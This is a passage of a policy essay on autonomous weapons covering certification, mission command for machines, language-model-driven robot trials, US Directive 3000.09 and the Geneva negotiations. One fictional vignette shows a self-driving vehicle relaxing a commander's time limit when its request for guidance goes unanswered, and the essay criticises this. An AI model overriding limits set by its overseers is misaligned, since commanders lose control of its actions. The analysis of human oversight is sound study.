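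Under Cummings's proposal, a senior official would first certify that a target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it remains so. The makers and the military would then have to show in rigorous tests that the weapon can identify and engage such a target better than a human could in similar circumstances. She also wants to end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. Cummings thinks that a Tomahawk cruise missile already meets the testing standard against fixed, well-mapped buildings, and that there would be an obligation to use a weapon that was better than humans at finding moving targets.

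She says nobody knows how to certify software that learns from examples, because engineers can't predict when it will misidentify something. She judged in 2019 that it was nowhere near good enough for moving targets. Ukraine's drones have since become much better at following a vehicle that a pilot has marked, but a test of tracking shows little about whether software can choose the right vehicle by itself.

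Patriot should be an easier case, since Cummings classes it as mainly an automated system, one that follows clear, repeatable rules. But a test might well have missed its fault. The 2003 rate was one shootdown in about 20,500 friendly sorties. If every flight carried the same independent risk, a trial with 1,000 friendly flights would have had a 95% chance of ending without an error. To be 95% sure that the true rate was below the 2003 rate, testers would have needed about 61,000 flights in a row without a shootdown.

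Simulation could supply the numbers, but only for situations that somebody thought to simulate. A Patriot battery shot down the Tornado because the aircraft's transponder failed silently, the battery lacked its codes and its communications equipment, and the flight path happened to lead towards it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) gives an example from the 1991 war. Patriot's software tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer long enough without restarting it for the error to matter. A battery at Dhahran failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks.

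Ding blames the distance between the contractors who write military software and the soldiers who use it. He wants soldiers involved from the start, because by the final tests it is too late to change the basic design. This is a serious problem for any certificate that comes only at the end. Poor design also casts doubt on the comparison with humans "in similar circumstances", because a soldier is easy to outperform if a poor display leaves them with one minute and one symbol.

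Armies can also stop respecting a certificate's limits. The 1984 guidance against automatic mode, which was based on studies, set such a limit, and the Army dropped it once the mode had proved useful against ballistic missiles.

Operators with more control still need good information. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control of Patriot, but it also wanted to repair the friend-or-foe system, share radar pictures between units and give aircraft safe corridors home. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry asked for every aircraft to test its transponder with a controller after take-off. These measures would help both a crew and an automatic system.

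A certificate could require some of them, for example by allowing automatic fire at anti-radiation missiles only if the battery has loaded the day's codes and has a data link to its headquarters. The battery that hit the Tornado met neither condition. Under that rule, its commander would have had to choose between switching the radar off, which would have left the troops it protected exposed to ballistic missiles, and keeping it on with no automatic defence against a missile aimed at the radar.

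## Orders that state a purpose instead of a target

All the commands so far specified what to hit, whether a building, a truck on a screen, a type of radar or anything that looked like an incoming missile. Command F tells the armed car to stop supplies from reaching a bridge and leaves the rest open, including what to hit. Officers routinely and deliberately give each other orders like this.

Under the military practice of mission command, a commander states the purpose of an operation, the limits on it and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose the means. The practice dates back about 150 years to the Prussian Army and is now NATO's overarching philosophy of command. *Meaningful Human Command*, a 2026 chapter by Hepworth, Assaad, Wyatt and Abbass, quotes the Australian military's summary, "what not how". The core of a mission command order is the commander's intent, a short statement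 of the purpose and the desired end.

Armies give orders that state a purpose because detailed plans go out of date. Devitt (2023) cites Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. A lieutenant told to take a hill by the northern track is stuck if the track turns out to be mined, unless the lieutenant also knows that the hill matters because it overlooks the supply road. The lieutenant can then look for another way up, or for another hill that overlooks the road.

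### Control for simple machines, command for capable ones

Hepworth and his co-authors think a machine can receive an order that states a purpose. They define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. That suits a machine with little autonomy, but they see it as a poor fit for a more capable one. An enemy can jam the link the operator needs to supervise the machine, and waiting for a human gives up the speed that was one reason to build it. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, in which a person sets the intent and limits and the machine chooses how to act within them. The machine must be fairly capable, since one that can do only a few things cannot interpret an intent or plan how to carry it out.

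They are right about jamming, as the drones in Ukraine show. But a commander who can't supervise a weapon can give it a narrower order instead of a broader one, as a Ukrainian pilot does by marking a truck before the link fails. Part of the dispute is also about what "control" means, since their definition is stricter than that of Horowitz and Scharre, who don't require a way to recall the weapon. A Harpy can circle for hours without supervision, which rules out control in the chapter's sense, but it can't be commanded either because it cannot interpret intent.

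The chapter also revises a 2020 assessment by R. J. Bunker of which principles of mission command a machine can meet.

| Principle | What it requires | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Confidence in both directions | No | No |
| Shared understanding | A common view of the problem, purpose and risks | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Acting for the stated purpose | Yes and no | Yes |
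| Mission orders | Reaching a result without instructions on how | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Independent action within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Taking and managing risks the commander allows | Yes | Yes |

The four upgrades rest partly on recent progress in AI and partly on a fictional vignette. The machine in the vignette understands its orders, but that is not evidence that real machines do. Hepworth and colleagues write that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined", so it is hard to see how a machine could be given a "yes" for it. Even the agreed "yes" for risk acceptance is generous. Software can calculate a risk, but the commander accepts it, because software has no life or career to lose.

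### A wounded soldier and a fallen tree

In the vignette, an attack leaves a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery, and enemy air defences rule out an evacuation by air. The commander tells an unarmed, self-driving ground vehicle aloud to get the soldier to the surgeons, and gives it priorities and limits. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast, exposed one, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one.

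The commander picks the partly covered route and puts concealment above speed. He or she tells the vehicle to "notify me with a recommendation" if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle repeats the mission back and sets off.

On the dry track the vehicle raises more dust than expected. It slows down, which adds 2–3%, and reports this. Then a fallen tree blocks the way. A detour would add 7%, so the vehicle requests guidance. The message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of this partway through the detour and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

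The chapter treats this as the initiative one would expect from a human subordinate. That's fair for an evacuation, since waiting at the tree might have killed the soldier. But the order didn't specify what to do if nobody answered, so the vehicle relaxed a limit. If the same software controlled the armed car, and the limit were the number of civilians who may be near a truck, an enemy could loosen that limit just by jamming the car's radio. A commander can approve a detour while the vehicle is still on it, but can't usefully approve a strike after it has killed someone. An order that states a purpose therefore has to specify which limits the machine may relax to achieve it, such as journey time, and which it may never relax.

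### A directive written in advance

Devitt's chapter proposes preserving responsibility by having people make the decisions earlier. People can't follow some machines in real time. A swarm does too many things at once, a countermeasure acts too fast, and an undersea drone is so slow that its operator's attention wanders.

Devitt uses the advance care directive from medicine as a model. Since the 1970s patients have written these directives, often to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation, in case they later lose the capacity to decide. The patient makes a life-and-death decision that other people carry out later.

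An "advance control directive" would do something similar for an autonomous system. Before deployment, a commander would work through many simulated scenarios with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down the fast systems and speed up the slow ones so that a person could follow what each one does. The commander would then sign a document that records, among other things:

- what the system can do, and the terrain and weather it can work in
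- the types of mission it may carry out, and their parameters
- the legal obligations that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does
- what the system must log for a later review

According to Devitt, people are morally responsible only if they decide freely, know the circumstances and can act on their decision. The Patriot crew, with one minute to decide and one symbol to go on, hardly met those conditions, but a commander with several weeks and a simulator might. A directive loses its force if the commander signed it without all the relevant facts, much as a patient's directive does if the patient was misled. If a strike goes wrong, investigators can compare the directive with the machine's log.

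Devitt acknowledges a weakness in the medical model. There is plenty of evidence that care directives don't lead to the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed. Devitt answers that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that the machine won't change its mind. Another objection is that a commander, unlike a patient, risks nothing by signing. Devitt replies that the commander risks legal liability and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong.

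Two other differences seem more serious. A patient decides about their own body, while a commander decides about people who haven't consented. Also, a doctor or relative reads the patient's directive at the bedside and may notice that it didn't foresee the situation, whereas only software applies the control directive at the moment of an attack.

The two chapters also take opposite approaches. Hepworth and his co-authors want the machine to interpret the commander's intent, while Devitt expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people, with many options and decision paths authorised in advance. Devitt's approach is safer for weapons, but it gives up much of the flexibility that makes mission command attractive. Devitt doesn't endorse any particular weapon, and claims only that if one is justified, it should have such a directive.

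### Stop supplies reaching the bridge

As an illustration, suppose that an enemy brigade holds the bridge and needs fuel to attack in the morning. To rule out the baker's van, the bridge itself and much else, the commander has to add at least the following to the order:

- **Permitted objects:** army fuel tankers of three listed models. No other vehicles, no buildings, no people on foot, and not the bridge.
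- **Area:** the eight kilometres of road between a quarry and the bridge, except for the village halfway.
- **Duration:** from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m., with at most six strikes.
- **Tolerated civilian harm:** no strike if the car detects anyone outside the tanker within 60 metres.
- **Conditions for stopping:** a stop signal from the operator, a lost radio link, a blocked camera, a white flag or a red cross.

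The order now looks much like command E, with a class of object, an area and a time limit. The purpose can still be useful. If the brigade leaves the bridge at midnight, a tanker on the road may still fit everything on the list, but hitting it no longer serves the purpose, which is a reason for the car to hold its fire. The purpose narrows the order if it works only as an extra condition, but it becomes dangerous if the machine can use it to add targets to the list.

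The commander can specify the area, the hours and the number of strikes in full, because a map, a clock and a counter are enough to check them, but the other additions need judgement.

The list of permitted objects leaves out a civilian lorry full of army fuel, which could be a lawful target because of its use. If the commander adds "civilian lorries carrying fuel for the brigade", the car has to work out what is in the lorry and who will receive it. An officer might infer this from a military escort or a report from an hour earlier, but nobody can list every such clue in advance.

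The 60-metre rule is easy to check but only a rough substitute for proportionality, because the military advantage of hitting one tanker depends on what happens to the others. Suppose ten tankers set out, and the brigade needs three loads to attack. If the car and other forces stop seven, three get through and the attack goes ahead. Stopping an eighth prevents the attack, so the eighth strike is worth far more than the seventh. But if three loads have already arrived by another road, even stopping all ten won't prevent the attack. A limit on tolerable harm that the commander sets at 9 p.m. can't be right in all these cases.

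Limits set for each strike also add up. A commander who tolerated one civilian death in each of six strikes would have authorised six deaths in total, perhaps without ever considering that number.

The stopping conditions cover only what the commander thought of. They don't include a ceasefire, or a bus full of families driving close behind a tanker for protection. The 60-metre rule would spare the bus if the car detected the people inside. An order to "stop if anything unusual happens" would work only if the car could distinguish what is unusual on a road in wartime. Devitt writes that a sensor might classify cardboard cut-outs as an enemy truck with 95% confidence, and that getting software to detect when its own readings are untrustworthy may be an intractable problem.

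A human could make some of these judgements during the mission if the car sent a picture and waited for an answer. If no answer came, it would have to hold its fire, unlike the vehicle in the vignette, which fired.

### Robots that take orders in plain language

The American military is already paying for software that accepts orders like these. In January 2026 it opened a $100 million contest for an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into machine action. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, quoted in the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), wanted people to give orders in plain language that states effects, constraints, timing and priorities. One sample order, reported by Breaking Defense (2026), tells the vehicles to hold position and save battery "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo".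 In November the Pentagon announced progress on the programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that later phases of the contest include finding and attacking targets, and that several defence officials wanted generative AI only to translate commands, not to control the drones. Unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) describe the same limit on OpenAI's technology.

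This distinction works for another of the sample orders, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", which leaves little to interpret. It doesn't work for the order about the bridge, because a program that translates "supplies" into a list of vehicles has largely chosen the targets.

The most informative tests used unarmed robots. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) describes field trials partly funded by the US Army Research Laboratory. A language model received a loosely worded order and an imperfect map, worked out which kinds of object mattered and planned the robot's actions. For example, when a user passed on reports of a blocked bridge, the model listed cars, trucks, pedestrians, cones, debris and barriers as relevant. The robot drove to the bridge, found a cone, a car and a person, and reported that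 the bridge was probably blocked.

The ground robot succeeded in 9 of 11 runs. One run failed because blowing leaves disrupted the robot's laser scanner and it lost track of its position, and the other failed because the robot lost contact with the language model. It is encouraging that neither failure came from misunderstanding an order, but 11 runs are very few. Even if they were independent trials of equal difficulty, the result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 98%. The second failure also weakens the case for using orders that state a purpose as an answer to jamming, at least for a robot that needs a radio link to plan.

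In a separate experiment, a drone scouted ahead for the ground robot, which had been ordered to assess a chemical spill. The pair succeeded in five of six runs. Without the drone or a map, the ground robot failed all three of its runs, and with a full map it succeeded in all three. The robot's information about the area seems to have mattered more than the wording of the order. In two data sets, 15–18% of the drone's object detections were false.

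Another order was to inspect a black vehicle at the end of a driveway. The vehicle was at the beginning, and in both runs the robot detected the mistake and found the vehicle. This is desirable in an inspection, but an armed car that did the same would be attacking something in a place the operator hadn't named, based on its own guess about what the operator meant. The system also has a module that rejects faulty plans, but it checks only whether a plan is well formed and physically possible, so it could accept a plan to attack a hospital.

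*Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher success rates for a similar system, which completed 100%, 93% and 87% of missions in three groups of increasing difficulty. However, the researchers first used an expert's template to standardise the users' descriptions, so the figures don't show how well the software handles an order from a tired commander over the radio.

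The company Scout AI has demonstrated an armed version. According to TechSpot, someone entered a command, a large AI model planned the mission, and smaller models on an off-road vehicle and its drones carried it out. One of the drones blew up an unarmed test truck. Scout AI says that its system submits the plan to the commander for approval and adjusts it as the situation changes. Unless the system resubmits the plan after changing it, the commander has approved only the first version. Neither this demonstration nor the two research projects measured whether the software can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

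### What a human subordinate adds

A lieutenant given the bare order about the bridge would know that it doesn't cover the bakery. The 2026 chapter answers that designers and officers can shape a machine's choices with constraints drawn from the same law, ethics and doctrine that guide the commander. They would certify the machine for its missions, train commanders with it and have it repeat its orders back. That would help, but repeating an order back would only reveal a limit the machine misheard, not one that neither side mentioned. The chapter concedes that machines are more likely to misinterpret orders in more complex environments. Devitt's remedy of writing more down and permitting less is more convincing, though it can't cover what nobody foresees.

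A lieutenant can also refuse an unlawful order. Neither chapter addresses this objection, but both contain material for a reply. A machine's built-in constraints could make it reject certain orders, such as one to attack a hospital, and a control directive can list prohibited actions. But someone with enough authority can rewrite the list. Devitt counts it as an advantage that a machine won't deviate from what its commander has authorised, but this isn't an advantage if the commander has authorised a crime.

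Unlike a lieutenant, a robot cannot refuse an order on grounds of conscience. The nearest substitute is the team that prepares the directive, since a legal adviser can object before anyone signs. This works for missions planned weeks ahead, but not for urgent orders given by radio, when there is no time for review.

Finally, a court can punish a lieutenant, but neither chapter proposes punishing a machine. Both look for responsible humans instead. Hepworth and his co-authors argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment, and so there is always a chain of responsibility. They want the military unit as a whole to be accountable. But identifying the people who made the decisions doesn't establish who was at fault. A long chain of decisions preceded the Belgrade bombing, and the people involved assumed that somebody else had checked the address. A commander's duty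 to prevent and punish subordinates' crimes doesn't obviously help either, because a machine can't commit a crime.

Devitt's proposal is better on this point because it ties particular functions to particular people. But it could also produce what Devitt calls a "cooked apple", a competent soldier who takes the blame for a decision the system gave them little part in. A commander who signs several hundred pages written mostly by engineers could easily end up in that position. The signature would show that the commander accepted responsibility, but not that they understood what the machine would do.

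## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

Devitt's control directive is only a proposal, but senior American officials already have to approve some autonomous weapons in advance. They approve a type of weapon rather than a plan for a particular mission. The requirement comes from Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, calls the revision the first major update. He led the group that drafted the original directive.

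The directive defines classes of weapon, sets requirements for design and testing, and sends some weapons to three senior officials for approval. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and neither version requires a human in the loop for every attack. It excludes mines, even landmines that attack without anybody choosing the victim.

### Who selected the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets by itself. Such a weapon is operator-supervised if its design lets an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

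Under the directive, a weapon supervised by a human still counts as autonomous. In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, ICRAC approved of this classification in the 2012 version because it treats weapons with a human "on the loop" the same as those with the human out of the loop. The Patriot shootdowns support this classification.

A semi-autonomous weapon may do almost everything except select the target. It may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself to the target in the final approach. A Ukrainian drone whose pilot has locked it onto a truck would count as semi-autonomous even after the radio link fails.

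One definition depends on what a weapon can do and the other on how it is meant to be used, so the same weapon may fit both. *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*, from the Lieber Institute, similarly calls the definitions imprecise because many existing weapons change category with their mode. The department partly dealt with this in 2023 by requiring senior approval for a weapon with both modes unless its autonomous use is exempt. The armed car, which a software switch could make autonomous, would need approval if the army intended to use the switch.

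### How specific a target group must be

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it. A commander could have argued that all enemy tanks of one model were a specific group. The 2023 version requires a "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular tank formation or flotilla, and excludes any general class or type of target, even a single model of tank.

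"The eight tanks in the column on the north road" is therefore a specific group, unlike "any T-72". "All the tanks in that wood" is harder to classify. The department's examples are groups that belong together whether or not anybody attacks them. If naming an area were enough to create a group, a commander could turn any class of target into one, and the exclusion of classes would mean very little. So an order to attack all the tanks in the wood probably requires some knowledge of which tanks are there.

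The definition doesn't require the operator to have seen the group or to know how many targets it contains, and it sets no maximum size. It also leaves open what happens if the group changes. For example, two tanks from another unit, which nobody selected, might join the column the operator selected after the weapon is launched.

A sensible test is whether the operator could tell which objects belong to the group without relying on the weapon's target profile. The Harpy crew with photographs of three radar sites could, so it has arguably selected a specific target group. The crew that knew only that somebody in the valley was shooting at aircraft could not. By this reading, the first crew uses the Harpy as a semi-autonomous weapon and the second uses it as an autonomous one, even though the weapon's settings are the same.

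### Classifying the car's commands

Command C, to strike the building at an address, makes the car semi-autonomous because the operator has selected one building. This holds even if the address is wrong, since the definitions concern who selected the target, not whether the selection was accurate. The bombs that hit the Chinese embassy would therefore also count as semi-autonomous.

Under command E, the car is an autonomous weapon system because "any military truck" in a district is a class of target. If an operator watches every attack and can halt the car, it is still an autonomous weapon system, but an operator-supervised one.

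Command D, to strike a described truck at an address, is the borderline case. If the operator knows of a particular truck and has good reason to think that nothing else there will match, the car resembles a homing missile that finds its target after launch. The department counts such missiles as semi-autonomous if their users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that only selected targets will be in view. But the maximum may not be high, since a crew that waits for the best moment may still have only a 60% chance that the right truck is the only match.

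If the operator only hopes that there is an army truck at the address, the car selects the target, and command D counts as autonomous. The operator would enter the same words in both cases, so an official couldn't classify the car from its software alone. The official would also need to know what the unit's procedures require an operator to find out before activating the car.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

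The best-known requirement in both versions is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version defines "appropriate". Because the requirement applies to the design, a weapon could meet it even if a tired operator approves every target without thinking. A separate clause requires the people who authorise or operate a weapon to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war.

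It would be hard to fix one level for every weapon. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while a drone pilot may have several minutes to study a parked gun. A rule that a person must examine each target for a minute would leave the ship unable to defend itself, but one that required only what the ship's crew can manage would be far too lax for a strike on a truck outside a school. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job was to update the policy in 2022, also defends its flexibility, saying in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the current version was meant to adapt to new technologies.

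Supporters can also argue that people exercise judgement before activation. The 2023 text supports this, because reviewers must check that the design allows judgement in the "envisioned planning and employment processes", a phrase missing from the 2012 version. A commander who spends a week establishing that a desert road will be empty of civilians has probably exercised more judgement than the Patriot crew that had a minute to decide and one symbol to go on. The argument is good when the commander has done that work, but the directive doesn't specify how much a commander must know about an area before sending a weapon into it.

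The directive similarly sets no maximum time or area for an attack. The 2023 text requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", or else stop or ask for further input. The car would comply if it stayed in its district for two hours, but also if the commander intended it to hunt trucks across a province for two weeks, though the law of war might forbid that order.

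### Testing and approval

The testing requirements cover both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Testers must use realistic conditions, include an adversary who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. A weapon that is changed after its first operational tests may need to be tested again, and the armed services must watch for changes in its surroundings that make more testing necessary.

The controls must also be understandable to trained operators, for example by showing clearly which actions the system will take by itself. The department added that example in 2023. Such a display might have helped the Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" and didn't realise that one would fire.

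The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it sets no thresholds itself and gives no acceptable error rate. In the 2012 version, the department claimed that testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected. In the 2023 version, it claimed only "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more honest, since even thousands of error-free Patriot trials could have failed to reveal the fault that mattered.

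When a weapon needs senior approval, three officials must agree before formal development, and three must agree again before operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They examine how much room the weapon leaves for human judgement, the risk to anything that isn't a target, the testing and the legal review. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets requires fresh approval, so approval to attack warships on the open sea wouldn't cover attacks on trucks in a city.

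The 2023 version exempts four kinds of weapon from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

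The defensive exemptions cover only weapons that target objects. Autonomous weapons that target people need senior approval, but the directive doesn't prohibit them. Patriot's automatic mode would presumably be exempt as base defence. The restriction to objects doesn't protect the crew of an aircraft that the software mistakes for a missile.

Command C would be exempt. Command E would need approval even with supervision, because a car hunting trucks in a district isn't defending anything against a sudden attack. Command D might need approval, depending on what the operator knows. An army that wanted to avoid the review would have an incentive to describe the car's use as the narrower version of D.

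### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, not a class or type |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Defensive exemptions | Bases and vehicles with people in them | Also uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Lost radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not attack a target that nobody selected | No separate rule |
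| Urgent waiver | Cannot remove the legal review | No exception for the legal review |

A drone designed to choose a new target whenever its link fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior approval unless another exemption applies. This makes the missing rule on lost links less important, but the old rule addressed jamming directly and was hard for an engineer to misunderstand.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 directive did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but another clause still requires the armed services to review the legality of their weapons. Any one of four senior officials can now request a waiver.

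Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the policy had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. Advocates and experts told the magazine that the revision had turned a vague review into a procedure officials could follow. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the department was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

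Outsiders can't easily judge how well the review process works. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't tell what level of judgement the reviewers found appropriate, or whether a weapon was reviewed at all. A flexible standard needs more outside scrutiny than a fixed one, because the people who apply it also decide what it means. The department has good reasons to keep some details secret, since an enemy who knew a target profile could design decoys to match it. But it could publish how many weapons it had approved, rejected or exempted by waiver without revealing any profile.

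### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the department got into a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to power them. The department is not publicly known to use models this advanced inside an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was largely about future weapons.

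The department wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The article describes the department's measures against Anthropic in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions". Anthropic's limit was stricter than the directive, which allowed a model to control an autonomous weapon if it passed the tests and any required review.

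Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the department's rejection of Anthropic's terms as a clear sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The dispute alone does not support so strong a conclusion, since a department could insist on setting its own limits and still set strict ones. Whether the department upholds meaningful safeguards depends on what it does with the directive.

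### New orders and bills in 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department has issued the update, so the 2023 definitions may no longer be current. The memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI, but it also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on.

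The department has also revised its doctrine for choosing targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes an unpublished version from April 2026 that envisions AI starting actions while humans monitor it. The version says the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems" and acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. If the AI selects and attacks targets under "human monitoring", the system would be at most an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the directive.

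Officials still promise more human involvement than the directive requires. One told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This is true only in the loose sense that somebody activates the weapon. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system expressly covers one that, once activated, attacks without further human action.

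Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would protect civilians in host countries and keep adversaries from manipulating weapons into causing friendly fire. Such manipulation is a real danger for any weapon that relies on a target profile, because an enemy who learns the profile may be able to make something else match it.

Members of Congress have also proposed putting parts of the policy into law. The Senate's defence bill, as NOTUS described it in June, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require it to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. The bill would make the directive's vague phrase legally binding without defining it. The reporting requirement could be more useful, because it would give people outside the department some evidence of how the weapons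 perform.

The directive covers weapons, not software that only recommends targets to a planner. A bill from the House Armed Services Committee would extend it to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. NOTUS reports that AI helped American forces identify likely targets in the 2026 war with Iran, and that the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it as a military facility. NOTUS doesn't establish that AI recommended the school. But if software had recommended the wrong building and a person had approved it, the weapon would still have been semi-autonomous, as under command C, and exempt from senior review.

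CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system. This would stop the department from classifying a strike by its last step alone. It could also bring so much ordinary planning software under review that officials would need new exemptions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the existing definitions instead.

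The department is preparing to use many more of these weapons. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build and provide autonomous systems across the armed forces. The command was still being set up on 2 December, when Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on an internal memo about the next steps. More weapons will mean more reviews for the same few senior officials, unless the department widens the exemptions or grants more waivers.

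## The Geneva negotiations on limits to autonomy

The American directive binds only American forces. Governments have been discussing common rules in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that now has 128 parties. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties work by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. In 2016 they set up an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The group was therefore to draft the contents of an agreement without deciding whether it would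 be binding.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised a draft as states commented on it. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains concrete limits on what an autonomous weapon may do. On the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group agreed on a weaker version.

### Which weapons the rules would cover

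Under the December draft, a weapon counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system if it can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It still counts if the operator has set the parameters of the target. Command E tells the armed car to strike any military truck in a district for two hours. It falls under the rules because the operator has set parameters but hasn't chosen a truck.

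*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the September version, which covers weapons capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, in den Bosch told the group that the test was what a system is capable of doing, not what its designers built it for. The rules would therefore cover the Harpy, which targets radars but can kill their crews.

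Aurel Sari, who wrote the article, sees a problem in another change. Earlier drafts covered technology "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the September version covers technology "operating together" with one. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon under the old wording, because the battery can fire without the data, but it might be under the new wording. The same is true of a surveillance drone that sends the armed car the positions of trucks. States might then have to put the drone through the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. In den Bosch maintained that the meaning hadn't changed, but Sari doubts this.

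States also disagreed about weapons whose targets people have chosen in advance. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, an account by a South Korean campaigner who attended, reports that the Red Cross, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted the phrase "group of specific targets", but the final text has "specific group of targets". Pakistan's delegate feared that a state could call everyone who matched a description, such as people in uniform or with weapons, a specific group and so keep its weapon outside the rules. The campaigner adds that farmers in khaki shirts with long tools might also match the description.

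In den Bosch's recorded understanding answers most of this objection. He said that the phrase refers to a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the system picks does not qualify. The Pentagon made almost the same distinction in 2023. But the chair's statement is not part of the text, so a government that prefers a looser reading can more easily ignore it.

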